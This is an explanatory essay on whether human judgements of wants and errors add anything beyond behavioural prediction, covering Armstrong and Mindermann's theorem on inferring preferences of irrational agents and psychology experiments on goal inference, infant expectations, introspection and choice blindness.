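# The objection that human judgements of rationality are fitted to behaviour after it has been predicted

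## Judging a choice to be a mistake, and the objection to such judgements

A judgement of rationality is a statement about how well a choice served what the chooser wanted. People often make such judgements, usually without the word "rational". Suppose a wedding guest watches a friend take a glass of champagne and later says that she wanted to stay sober and slipped. The guest is crediting her with a want (staying sober) and an error (the slip). Neither explains her choice alone, since someone who wanted to stay sober and made no errors would have left the glass on the tray. Another guest who saw the same thing might say that she had fancied a drink all evening and finally had one, which credits her with a different want and no error. Both remarks are verdicts, meaning judgements that a particular choice was rational or was a mistake.

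One objection to taking verdicts seriously is that people may predict what others will do, and do it fairly well, without any idea of wants or errors, much as a commuter predicts a late train. On this view, once they know or have predicted the behaviour, they describe it as the result of a want and an error, choosing the two to fit the behaviour. If so, the description adds nothing to the prediction, and the wedding guests don't really disagree.

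The question matters in practice for value learning, the attempt to get an AI system to find out what people want or value from their behaviour or other evidence. According to *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), researchers mainly infer values from behaviour. A system that knew what people wanted could help them avoid mistakes that it would repeat if it merely copied them, but its designers would first need a way to tell which wedding guest was right.

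### Wants, errors and what behaviour can settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) state the problem precisely in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A policy, written π, is a full description of what an agent does in every situation. A reward function R represents what the agent wants by giving each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. A planner p is the rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all the agent's biases and limitations, such as forgetfulness and impatience. When p(R) = π, the pair (p, R) is a decomposition of the policy, with the agent's wants in R and its errors in p.

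Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, given an assumed planner. Researchers usually assume that people choose the best action, or that they do so with some random noise, so that good actions are likely and bad ones occasional. But human errors are more regular than random noise. If a woman slips every Saturday, someone using a method that allows only for random noise will conclude that she wants to slip.

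Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone is not enough for an obvious remedy, which is to infer the planner and the reward function together. Their theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that returns π for every reward function. So whatever the woman at the wedding did, and whatever anyone says she wanted, some account of her errors is consistent with both.

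Milder ambiguities were already known. Behaviour cannot reveal the scale of R, but this doesn't matter because doubling every value leaves the ranking of options unchanged. If an agent always acts optimally, an observer can resolve other ambiguities by watching it in more kinds of environment. More observation cannot resolve the new ambiguity, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows the person's entire policy, including what they would do in situations that never arise.

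A wrong guess can have serious consequences. The regret of a policy π under a reward function R is the gap between the best achievable value and the value the policy achieves, or Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R). Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that for any policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function. An assistant that cannot rule out any reward function therefore has no safe policy.

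Some decompositions exist for every policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann call three of these degenerate. Suppose a woman has dieted since January, eats sensibly nearly every day, and takes a piece of cake at an office party.

In the indifferent decomposition, she wants nothing. Every action has value 0, and her planner produces her actual behaviour regardless of the rewards. In the greedy decomposition, she wants to do exactly what she does. Her reward function gives 1 to whatever action her policy contains and 0 to everything else, and she takes the action with the highest immediate reward. At the party, taking the cake has value 1 and declining it has value 0, so she takes it. The anti-greedy decomposition reverses the signs of both the reward function and the planner. Taking the cake has value −1 and declining it has value 0, but she always takes the action with the lowest reward, so she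 still takes the cake.

The signs of both the planner and the reward function can be reversed in the sensible account too. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, then (−p, −R) yields the same policy as (p, R), but choices judged correct under one pair are judged mistakes under the other.

| Account of the dieter | What she wants | How she chooses | Was the cake a mistake? |
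|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing | By a fixed list of actions, whatever the rewards | No, since nothing could be better or worse |
| Greedy | To do whatever she in fact does | Highest immediate reward | No, and she never makes one |
| Anti-greedy | To avoid whatever she in fact does | Lowest immediate reward | Yes, like everything else she does |
| Sensible | To lose weight | Fairly well, with lapses when tempted | Yes |
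| Sensible, signs reversed | To keep the weight on | Against her own aim, with lapses when tempted | No, it is one of her rare successes |

All five accounts agree on every bite she will ever take.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the sensible account

Nobody believes the odd accounts of the dieter, and a natural complaint is that they look contrived. When several theories fit the data, scientists tend to prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Stuart Armstrong recalls in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* (2017), an informal version of the argument, that he had hoped the principle would work here too.

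The measure of simplicity in the paper is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Applying the planner of the simplest decomposition to its reward function gives the policy π, and this takes one short instruction. A planner that ignores its input and returns π, paired with a reward of zero everywhere, is the indifferent decomposition. The greedy decomposition uses a reward function that returns 1 when an action matches π and 0 when it does not, and adding two minus signs gives the anti-greedy one. Each construction adds a small fixed amount of program, so the complexity of every degenerate decomposition is within a small constant of the simplest one's. The complexity of the reversed version of the sensible account is likewise within a small constant of the sensible account's.

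This much has been proved for programming languages in which those steps are short. The condition matters because one could invent a language in which the sensible account of the dieter is written as "0" and every other account takes many pages. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by definition. They also sketch a proof that the result holds when the measure counts a program's running time as well as its length, although for the greedy and anti-greedy decompositions they have to let the planner inspect the program that computes the reward. Requiring only the planner or only the reward function to be simple doesn't help, because the greedy decomposition has about the simplest possible planner and the indifferent one has the simplest possible reward function.

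Engineers who train AI systems use regularisation, which penalises complicated models during training, rather than computing Kolmogorov complexity. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who introduced a reposting of Armstrong's article, warned that the proof does not clearly carry over to every regularisation technique, though he took it as a sign that they would fail too.

Armstrong and Mindermann also hold that the reasonable decomposition is much more complicated than the degenerate ones, so that a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answers. They call this a conjecture and describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative. By "reasonable" they mean compatible with human judgements about rationality, and defining that formally would come close to solving the original problem. They instead offer evidence that those judgements are complicated. A full account of someone's errors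 would have to specify how strongly each bias affects that person in each setting, and thousands of years of thought about rationality have produced no simple recipe for writing one. They infer that a reasonable decomposition contains information that the policy lacks. This inference is open to dispute, because an account can be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour.

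The conjecture matters less than it may seem. Even if it is false and the sensible account of the dieter is the simplest, the opposite account, in which she wants to keep the weight on and nearly always fails, is only a couple of minus signs longer. A strict enough preference for simplicity would still favour the sensible account, but the difference between what a person wants and the exact opposite would then depend on a few characters of code.

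In the comments under the reposted article, one reader suggested using common sense to narrow down the reward functions. The reader described going into the kitchen, picking up a knife and making a sandwich, when self-injury was equally possible, and proposed rejecting any reward function on which the sandwich was the wrong choice. Armstrong agreed that this rules out particular bad candidates. But he answered that a great many more remain, and that a person who keeps adding examples until only the right reward function is left has in effect written it by hand. The example also begs the question slightly, because anyone who counts the sandwich as a success has already judged the choice.

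Looking inside a person's head raises a similar problem. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a full house, which loses only if her opponent Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting as if he does. Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this hand, but both lead her to call. If Alice ran on a computer program, an observer could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. That would settle what she wants only if the part of the program labelled as an estimate from the cards really is one. Brains have no such labels, so an observer has to supply them. In practice people would watch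 Alice on other evenings, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting what they see already requires many assumptions about what humans are like.

### The argument from agreement

The theorem appears to rule out judging other people's wants and errors, yet people do this every day and mostly agree. Armstrong's *Humans interpreting humans* gives examples that hardly anyone would dispute. Someone who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is probably angry. Drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. Someone who confides an intimate secret probably trusts the listener. Even the person being described usually agrees.

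Armstrong and Mindermann use the puzzle to argue that people share normative assumptions, which select one decomposition over another although both produce the same behaviour. Behaviour fits every reward function, and simplicity does not determine which decomposition is right. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. If people had only behaviour and a preference for simplicity to go on, their judgements would vary widely, and some would sincerely say that the dieter wants to be heavier. Their judgements do not vary this way, so people must share some further assumptions, which they cannot have derived from observation.

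The step about observation also applies to what children hear from their parents, such as "he didn't mean it" and "you'll be sorry tomorrow", because talk is behaviour and the policy already includes every word a person would say. A child who takes "he didn't mean it" as information about what someone wanted has assumed a connection between what people say and what they want. The argument does allow a weaker kind of learning, in which a child learns by imitation to say "he didn't mean it" on the occasions when adults say it.

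Armstrong's explanation of the agreement is evolutionary. He writes that natural selection is lazy, so people all use the same mental machinery to assess one another and themselves. He does not claim that this gets round the theorem. He explicitly assumes that if two people are human, each one's picture of the other's preferences and rationality is informative about the other's actual preferences and rationality. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he draws the hopeful conclusion that researchers need not discover the right assumptions from first principles, because they could extract the ones people already use.

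Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and experiments in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles and sometimes changed their minds when they heard an argument. They use this variation to support their conjecture about complexity, and later use agreement to support shared assumptions. The two uses are compatible because the differences between cultures are small compared with the full range of possible decompositions, in which the dieter may want anything at all. The argument requires only far more agreement than chance would give, and the examples of the punch and the secret make it hard to deny that there is that much.

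### The objection in three claims

The argument from agreement starts from the observation that people judge what others want and how well they go about getting it. Armstrong made this observation in the discussion under his 2017 post. A commenter asked how he knew, and suggested that people might make judgements about predicted behaviour and "retrofit stories about rationality and values onto that". Somebody replied that we know by introspection. Another reader thought introspection was suspect in these matters and unavailable when the subject is somebody else. The defender of introspection answered that people state such judgements openly. That is true, but it does not show how people arrive at the judgements, which is what the commenter had questioned.

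That exchange is short, and no published text seems to develop the objection in full. What can be put together from it and from neighbouring ideas is a reconstruction with three parts:

- The order claim: people predict behaviour without using any idea of wants or errors.
- The fitting claim: people assign wants and errors afterwards, so as to match the behaviour.
- The redundancy claim: verdicts therefore contain nothing beyond the prediction.

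Different people hold different parts of this objection. The commenter suggested the order and fitting claims but not the redundancy claim. In *Rationalization is rational*, the psychologist Fiery Cushman describes people who act first and then supply beliefs and desires to explain the act, like someone who takes the last cookie and explains that nobody else need now feel awkward about it. This is part of the fitting claim, applied to one's own behaviour. Another participant in the discussion under Armstrong's post thought that values are only a useful way of describing behaviour, not things in the brain. This comes close to the redundancy claim, but the participant thought such descriptions were useful for predicting people (or punishing them), and the order claim rules out their use in prediction.

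Armstrong accepts a small part of the objection. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* he allows that a superintelligent AI could predict human behaviour perfectly and still conclude that humans are fully rational. Predicting people well therefore does not require attributing to them the errors they ordinarily attribute to each other. But he does not think humans work this way. He suspects that human prediction evolved on top of people's understanding of goals, including their own, because this was easier than running the two separately. If he is right, the claim that prediction comes before judgements of rationality is false of humans, even though it could be true of a machine.

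Either the fitting claim or the order claim can be true without the other. A detective may predict a suspect's next move from a motive and then, when the suspect does something else, revise the motive to fit. The fitting claim is true of this detective, but the order claim is false. A manager may expect an employee to be late on Friday only because the employee was late on the last ten Fridays, and may call the lateness a mistake because the employee said on Monday that he meant to be punctual. Here the order claim is true, but the fitting claim is false because the employee had said what he wanted before he was late.

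They also support different conclusions. If the order claim holds, psychological theories on which people predict each other's actions by grasping each other's desires are wrong. If the fitting claim holds, verdicts are weak evidence about what was going on in someone at the moment of choice, because whoever passed the verdict chose the desire to fit the action. The conclusion that matters most for value learning is that a machine able to predict people perfectly has nothing left to learn about what they value, and this conclusion needs the redundancy claim.

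A judgement is not redundant just because it comes after a prediction, although the word "therefore" in the redundancy claim suggests that it is. Suppose a magistrate has convicted the same man of drunk driving four times and fully expects a fifth offence. Her forecast rests on his record and involves no theory of what he wants. A bookmaker with the same record would reach the same odds and have no opinion about the driving. When the man offends again, the magistrate's condemnation still adds something to her forecast, because it rests on a standard she did not use to make it.

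An objector will say that the law gave the magistrate her standard in advance, whereas people make up the dieter's wants after she has eaten the cake. That is a fair reply, but it relies on the fitting claim, which does not establish redundancy either. All five accounts of the dieter match her behaviour perfectly, so requiring a match rules none of them out. Yet nearly everyone asked about her afterwards would give the same account. They must be using some labelling rule to get from behaviour to wants and errors, and her behaviour does not determine which rule. A shared rule that selects one decomposition among several with the same behaviour is by definition a normative assumption. So the core of the argument from agreement would survive even if the order and fitting claims were both true.

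The choice of rule also affects what counts as helping someone. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, another of Armstrong's posts, starts with two physical theories that make identical predictions, so no data can distinguish them and either will do for prediction. Two sets of preferences can also be "prediction-identical", but anyone who wants to help the dieter has to choose between them. Helping her means moving the cake out of sight if she wants to lose weight, but cutting her a second slice if she wants to keep the weight on.

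The objector can retreat to a narrower position, that judgements of rationality may be only a shared way of labelling behaviour, which children learn by imitating their parents and which carries no information about the person. Constellations are similar. People agree about which stars belong to Orion because they share a rule for grouping stars, but the positions of the stars don't determine that rule, and someone who already has a chart of every star's position learns nothing more about a star from hearing that it is in Orion. On this view Armstrong and Mindermann are right that people share assumptions but wrong to hope that the assumptions lead to what anyone wants. The comparison would fail if the labelling rule depends on something about the person that a record of behaviour leaves out, or if the judgements were never meant as descriptions. Armstrong's examples in *Normative assumptions*,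 where the same behaviour counts as a bias in one setting and as perfectly rational in another, challenge the comparison on both grounds.

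## How people predict what others will do

The order claim is the part of the objection that experiments can test most directly. Suppose a man has watched his neighbour cycle down Mill Lane every morning for a year. He can expect to see her there tomorrow without knowing why she goes. But if the council closes Mill Lane, he cannot work out from past mornings alone which street she will use instead. If he knows that she is going to the station, he can work out that she will probably take Canal Street. According to the order claim, people do not predict behaviour by reasoning from goals in this way.

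### Predicting from what someone wants

Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes the best-known method of predicting behaviour from wants, which he called the intentional stance. The predictor decides to treat somebody as a rational agent, then works out what that agent ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. The predictor expects the agent to do whatever furthers those wants, given those beliefs.

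Dennett gives rules for working out what a person believes and wants. Under these rules, people believe the truths that matter to their interests and that their experience has made available, so the cyclist who rode up to the barrier yesterday knows that the lane is closed. They want things that need no further reason, such as food, comfort and freedom from pain, and whatever they think will get them those things. The predictor starts by assuming that people are perfectly rational and "revises downward as circumstances dictate". Dennett leaves irrationality aside as a knotty problem. His predictor therefore uses wants from the start, but may not take errors into account until a prediction fails.

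He contrasts this method with predicting from physics, as a cook does when she knows what will happen to a pot left on the burner, and with predicting from design, as people do with alarm clocks. He says people use the intentional stance all the time, so habitually that they overlook it. But he also thinks it works on clams, chess computers and thermostats, which makes its success weak evidence against the order claim. One person may correctly predict what a thermostat will do by treating it as wanting the room at 20 degrees, and another may do so by knowing that it switches off at 20.

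Armstrong guesses that people have an empathy module, E, which estimates someone's preferences from the history of their behaviour, h, and a prediction module, P, which uses that estimate to predict what they will do. A prediction is then P(E(h)), whereas on the order claim people predict behaviour directly from h. Armstrong thinks everyone has much the same E, so the person being observed should reach an estimate similar to an observer's by applying E to a private record of their own deliberations. He expects both modules to fail with unfamiliar minds, such as people who have radically modified themselves.

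He offers no experiment to support this arrangement. It is also possible that people have both kinds of predictor and use E only when habit yields no prediction.

### Working backwards from an action

A predictor who relies on wants usually has to infer them from what the person has already done. Inverse planning is a procedure for this. It assumes that the person chooses roughly rationally, calculates how likely the observed actions would be under each possible goal, and then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

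P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose the neighbour sets out on a Saturday, and the man thinks she is equally likely to be going to the station or the swimming pool. She can ride through the park or round it by the road. The park route is two minutes quicker to the pool, but both routes take equally long to the station. Suppose each minute a route saves doubles the odds that she takes it. Then she rides through the park with probability 4/5 if she is going to the pool, and 1/2 if she is going to the station.

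She takes the road. The probability that she is going to the station rises from 1/2 to

(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/5 × 1/2) = 5/7.

The man can now predict her next move. Beyond the park, the station is to the left and the pool is to the right. A wrong turn would delay her by three minutes, so the odds that she turns the correct way are 8 to 1. He averages over the two goals, giving the station a weight of 5/7 and the pool 2/7, and the probability that she turns left is 5/7 × 8/9 + 2/7 × 1/9 = 2/3.

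The doubling rule is a case of a general formula in which an action's probability is proportional to e^(β × value). Someone with a high β almost always takes the best option, and someone with a β of zero chooses at random. The goal fixes the reward function and β is part of the planner, so this predictor reaches its prediction through a simple decomposition into planner and reward function.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people's judgements follow this procedure. Participants watched a dot, which the experimenters described as an intelligent alien, move through simple mazes. In one experiment, 16 people saw 99 clips that stopped partway and rated which of three marked places the alien was heading for. Another 16 saw longer paths and rated which goal the alien had at an earlier moment. In a third experiment, 23 people watched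 an alien complete one or more journeys and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

Baker and colleagues compared people's average answers with those of four models. One gave the alien a single fixed goal, another allowed the goal to change, and a third allowed a stop on the way. The fourth was a simple heuristic under which the alien is heading for whatever it last moved towards. The table gives the correlation between each model's answers and people's, where 1 is a perfect match.

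| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The heuristic did almost as well as the best model in the first two experiments, but their predictions differed in mazes where a wall had a gap. In some clips the alien went round the wall, and its latest steps pointed equally towards places A and B. The heuristic gave A and B equal chances. People rated A nearly twice as likely, because they took into account that an alien heading for B could have gone straight through the gap. Even where the heuristic succeeds, it gives little support to the order claim, since it is a way of guessing goals.

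The experimenters had told these participants that the aliens were moving towards goals, and had asked about the goals. The results therefore show that people can infer goals when asked, but not that they do so whenever they predict. The third experiment is better evidence, because its participants rated only routes. In some mazes the alien went out of its way to reach a particular spot, while in others a wall meant that every route passed through it. Participants expected the alien to make a detour to the spot only in the mazes where it had gone out of its way. If they had merely counted its past visits, without thinking about goals, they would have expected the detour in both kinds of maze.

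### Inferring preferences from choices

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, applied the same idea to choices between bags of candy. They gave students 47 cards, each showing the bags on offer and the one that somebody took. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for candy X. Someone who takes a single piece of X when four other candies are on offer probably likes X, but taking a bag of X and three other candies over a bag with only one candy reveals little, because almost anyone would do the same. About half of the 85 students instead ranked choices between sets of electric shocks, judging how well the chooser tolerated one particular shock.

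A model that inferred preferences by Bayes' rule produced rankings that correlated with the students' average ranking at 0.98 for candy and 0.90 for shocks. Jern and colleagues did not tune this model to the students' answers. They compared it with a model that scored each card on up to ten surface features, such as the number of candies in the chosen bag and the number of bags passed over, without representing a person making a choice. On cards left out of the fitting, the feature-based model's correlations averaged 0.77 for candy and 0.69 for shocks. A version less prone to fitting noise reached 0.85 and 0.88, almost matching the Bayesian model for shocks.

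In the shock group, a single feature with a fitted weight described 21 of 39 students better than the Bayesian model did. The best feature differed from student to student, and fitting the weight gave the single-feature model an advantage, but some of these students may well have been using a shortcut.

In Armstrong's terms, the study is good evidence that people have something like E. It doesn't show whether they pass the result to P, because the students never had to predict anyone's next choice.

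### What infants expect

Adults, unlike infants, have years of practice in talking about wants, and might bring that talk to a laboratory task without using it elsewhere. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) reports a test of whether one-year-olds expect an agent to reach its goal by the most sensible means. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) describes the design. Infants watched a small circle jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle until they were used to it. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. The infants looked longer when the small circle jumped as before than when it went straight across, and psychologists take longer looking as a sign of surprise. An infant who only extended the past pattern would have expected another jump.

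In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) tested a more demanding inference on 80 infants. A cartoon agent jumped a low barrier to reach one character but refused to jump a medium one. To reach another character, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. If the agent acts only when the reward outweighs the effort, the first character is worth less to it than a medium jump and the second is worth more. It should therefore prefer the second when both are equally easy to reach.

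The infants seemed to expect the agent to choose the character it had made more effort for. They looked for 28.4 seconds on average when it chose the character it had made less effort for, and for 21.8 seconds when it chose the other. The agent had reached the two characters equally often, so the infants could not have predicted its choice by counting its past visits. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the barriers with ramps (30.9 seconds against 27.1) and with trenches (23.1 against 17.5), so the infants were probably not relying on one physical cue, such as the height of the jump.

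Other experiments suggest that infants can also predict behaviour from less information. Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, found that infants expected an agent to keep pursuing its earlier goal when new options appeared, even though they had no evidence of how it ranked the options. In *Better Together* (2024), 14-month-olds looked longer when an agent took a hard way to a goal than when it took an easy one (10.3 seconds versus 8.1).

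Csibra and Gergely deny that such expectations require any idea of a mind. They compare two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only a future state of the world, whereas "it wanted to be on the other side" mentions a state of the chicken. An infant can predict the circle's path from its destination, the obstacles, and the principle that it will take the most efficient route available. Csibra and Gergely think children add beliefs and desires later, partly to make sense of people who act on false beliefs.

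If infants predict behaviour without attributing mental states, the claim that prediction comes first survives for them in one sense. But an infant who assigns an agent a destination and expects it to get there efficiently is already using a crude reward function and planner, whether or not the infant places them in a mind. The studies also count against the idea that people acquire the concept of wanting only as a way of talking, by copying their parents, because ten-month-olds have hardly begun to talk.

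### Whether predictors allow for mistakes

To judge whether someone is rational, people need an idea of error as well as an idea of what the person wants, and the experiments are less helpful on error. Jern and colleagues asked 30 people to compare pairs of choices, such as somebody picking candy X once and somebody making the same choice several times. If participants had assumed that people always choose what they like best, the repetitions would have added nothing. Instead, they treated the repetitions as further evidence of a liking for X, and their answers went against that assumption in all eight comparisons.

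But Jern and colleagues included randomness in the model to cover hidden influences, such as calorie counts or a desire for variety, so an imperfect choice need not be an error. Someone who likes X best but takes something else may have made a mistake or may have wanted a change. The model treats these cases alike, so its success doesn't show which explanation the participants had in mind.

Baker and colleagues open their paper with an example of the same difficulty. A woman walking down the street stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. Only the first explanation attributes her path to a failure of execution. In the maze experiments, the model with one fixed goal could explain detours only as noise, and it matched people's answers less well than the model in which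 the goal could change. When a path looked odd, people seem to have revised their view of what the alien wanted more readily than they attributed the path to error. They had been told that the aliens were intelligent, which may have encouraged this.

Human errors are regular, so a model of error as random noise captures little of them. Jern and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, *Learning the preferences of ignorant, inconsistent agents*, on how adults take departures from optimal choice into account. Ignorance and inconsistency are closer than random noise to the errors people mention when they judge someone's rationality. But allowing for these errors when inferring what someone wants is different from using them to predict what she will do next.

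### Prediction from habit, role and character

Philosophers often illustrate everyday prediction with examples such as predicting that Mary will miss the faculty meeting because she believes Fred will be there and she cannot stand him. In *Do Apes Read Minds?*, the philosopher Kristin Andrews (2012) considers such reasoning a small part of how people predict behaviour. She accepts that people think about one another's beliefs and desires, but holds that they more often think about moods, personality, past behaviour, and what a person should do given her social role and the norms of her culture. For example, people can expect a shopper to go to the checkout before she leaves the shop without thinking about what she wants.

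According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Andrews takes four methods of prediction from social psychology. People predict from the situation, from themselves, from stereotypes and from character traits. Predicting from oneself is awkward for both sides, because a woman who asks what she would do in her brother's place relies on her own wants but may never form a judgement about his.

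Stereotypes better fit the claim that prediction comes before judgements of rationality. *How stereotypes shape our perceptions of other minds*, on the site iCog, describes a proposal by Anika Fiebich and Max Coltheart that people store associations between a social category, a situation and a behaviour. Someone who associates police officers and donut shops with a certain behaviour can predict that behaviour when an officer walks into a donut shop, without any view about what the officer wants.

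Traits are harder to classify because many look like wants or errors. "Greedy" seems to describe what someone wants, and "forgetful" a way he fails to get it. Andrews (2008), in *It's in your nature*, argues that a trait is not shorthand for a belief or desire, and that people can use traits to predict without understanding either. This is plausible for familiar behaviour. A child who has noticed that greedy people take the last slice can predict that a greedy uncle will take it. But if the uncle has to choose between a small gift today and a large legacy that depends on his good manners, the child can't use that rule to predict his choice. An adult who considers what the uncle wants can at least guess.

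Andrews's pluralism therefore supports a restricted version of the order claim and contradicts the general one. It also separates prediction from explanation, which the intentional stance treats as one activity. According to the review, she thinks theorists overlooked other ways of predicting behaviour because they assumed that people predict it by the same means they use to explain it. A person might predict an action from habit and mention desires only when asked to explain it.

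### What a good fit can establish

Even a correlation of 0.97 only measures agreement between two sets of answers. Psychologists who study prediction have a problem much like the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because a participant's ratings are behaviour, and different mental processes could produce the same ratings. Jern and colleagues tried three formulas for how a chooser turns preferences into choices, and for candy the correlation ranged only from 0.96 to 0.98. The fit supports the general idea that people reason backwards from a choice, but it doesn't show which formula, if any, they use.

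A model can match a group's average even when many people in the group are doing something else, which adds to the uncertainty. Baker and colleagues also chose different parameter values for different experiments, and the model that did best on current and earlier goals was not the one that did best on future routes. Some of the models' success may therefore come from picking the right kind of goal for each task.

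The results do rule out some processes. The maze answers must have depended on gaps that the alien could have used and on walls that made its detours necessary. A predictor that only extends past movements takes no account of gaps or walls. A large enough store of memorised cases could in principle produce the right answers, but the participants had presumably never seen these mazes before.

### Where the order claim holds

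The order claim does not hold for all predictions. When circumstances change, people, even infants, expect behaviour that is not part of the past pattern, as they would if they were tracking a goal. The claim is most plausible for routine behaviour in familiar settings, such as the shopper at the checkout or the cyclist while Mill Lane is open. In those settings, predictions based on habit usually match predictions based on wants, so a correct prediction does not show which the predictor used.

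More of the claim holds for errors than for wants. Suppose a colleague expects the dieter to eat cake at the next office party. He may expect this only because she ate cake at the last three parties, which requires no notion of a lapse. Or he may think she wants to lose weight but cannot resist cake when it is in front of her. Neither the maze experiments nor the candy experiments can distinguish these two ways of predicting. A better test would be to tell him that the cake will stay in the kitchen this time and ask whether he still expects her to eat it.

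## How people explain behaviour after the fact

A wedding guest may be sure that her friend wants to stay sober, then see the friend drink champagne and decide that the friend had wanted a drink all along. According to the fitting claim, people generally attribute wants and errors to others in this way. Most of the evidence for this claim comes from experiments in which people explain their own behaviour, so it bears only indirectly on how people judge others.

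### Wrong accounts of one's own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People favoured the pair furthest to the right, choosing it almost four times as often as the pair furthest to the left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

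In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and were later asked to name things such as a detergent. Learning a relevant pair raised the chance that a student gave the answer it hinted at (here, the brand Tide) from 10% to 20%. Students explained their answers by saying, for example, that their mothers used Tide. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all could still recall the words.

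Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain a choice by asking themselves what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by recalling how they made it. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have considered why people enjoy parties, then checked that the people he most dislikes were not there.

If that is right, a stranger should be able to explain the man's enjoyment about as well as he can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on a job applicant. The file varied in five respects, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant and reported how each fact had influenced their judgements. Other participants, who never saw a file, guessed how such facts would influence a person. The table gives the correlations.

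| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports and actual influence |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic to clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How intelligent | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How flexible | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers knew what had affected their view of the applicant's intelligence, but the outsiders knew it just as well. Both groups were wrong in much the same way about what had affected the other three judgements.

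This weakens one part of the argument from agreement. Armstrong points out that people usually accept an observer's account of their behaviour. If the person and the observer draw on the same theory of why people do things, they will agree whether or not the theory fits the case, so their agreement doesn't confirm the account. Nisbett and Wilson also hold that people have these theories before the choice, or at least independently of it. A shared theory of this kind is therefore a labelling rule that limits how freely people can fit explanations to behaviour.

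Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The shoppers knew they wanted to pick out the best stockings, as the interviewer had asked, but were mistaken about why one pair seemed best. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related criticism that sceptics confuse a decision process with its psychological causes. A shopper may know that she compared four pairs and settled on the last without knowing why it appealed to her.

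*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether people know what they want. Participants chose between rental homes that differed in several attributes, and between films. They then reported how much weight they thought they had given each attribute, and a statistical model estimated the weights from each person's choices. The correlation between reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists expected a much lower correlation for homes. The average prediction among 147 of them was 0.44, and senior faculty predicted 0.32.

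Observers then saw the same choices and tried to work out the weights, with a bonus for accuracy. The choosers' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the weights for homes as the observers' estimates did, and five times as much for films. The reports therefore met Nisbett and Wilson's standard, that a report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's. The contrast with the stockings may be partly because the experimenters told the choosers at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. The choosers were less good at describing their method than their priorities. Only about 35% correctly identified the combination of shortcuts they had used for homes, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

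### Reasons for choices nobody made

The stocking experiment shows that many shoppers must have been wrong about their reasons, but not which ones. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individuals who gave wrong reasons. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

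Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Johansson and colleagues put the total at no more than 26% even after counting every suspicion that came out later. The rest of the time, participants usually explained a choice they had not made, which the experimenters called choice blindness. Some explanations mentioned features that only the wrong face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say he liked her dark hair. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations no less confident, detailed or emotional than the others. A few participants gave what must have been their original reason, such as praising a woman's smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman.

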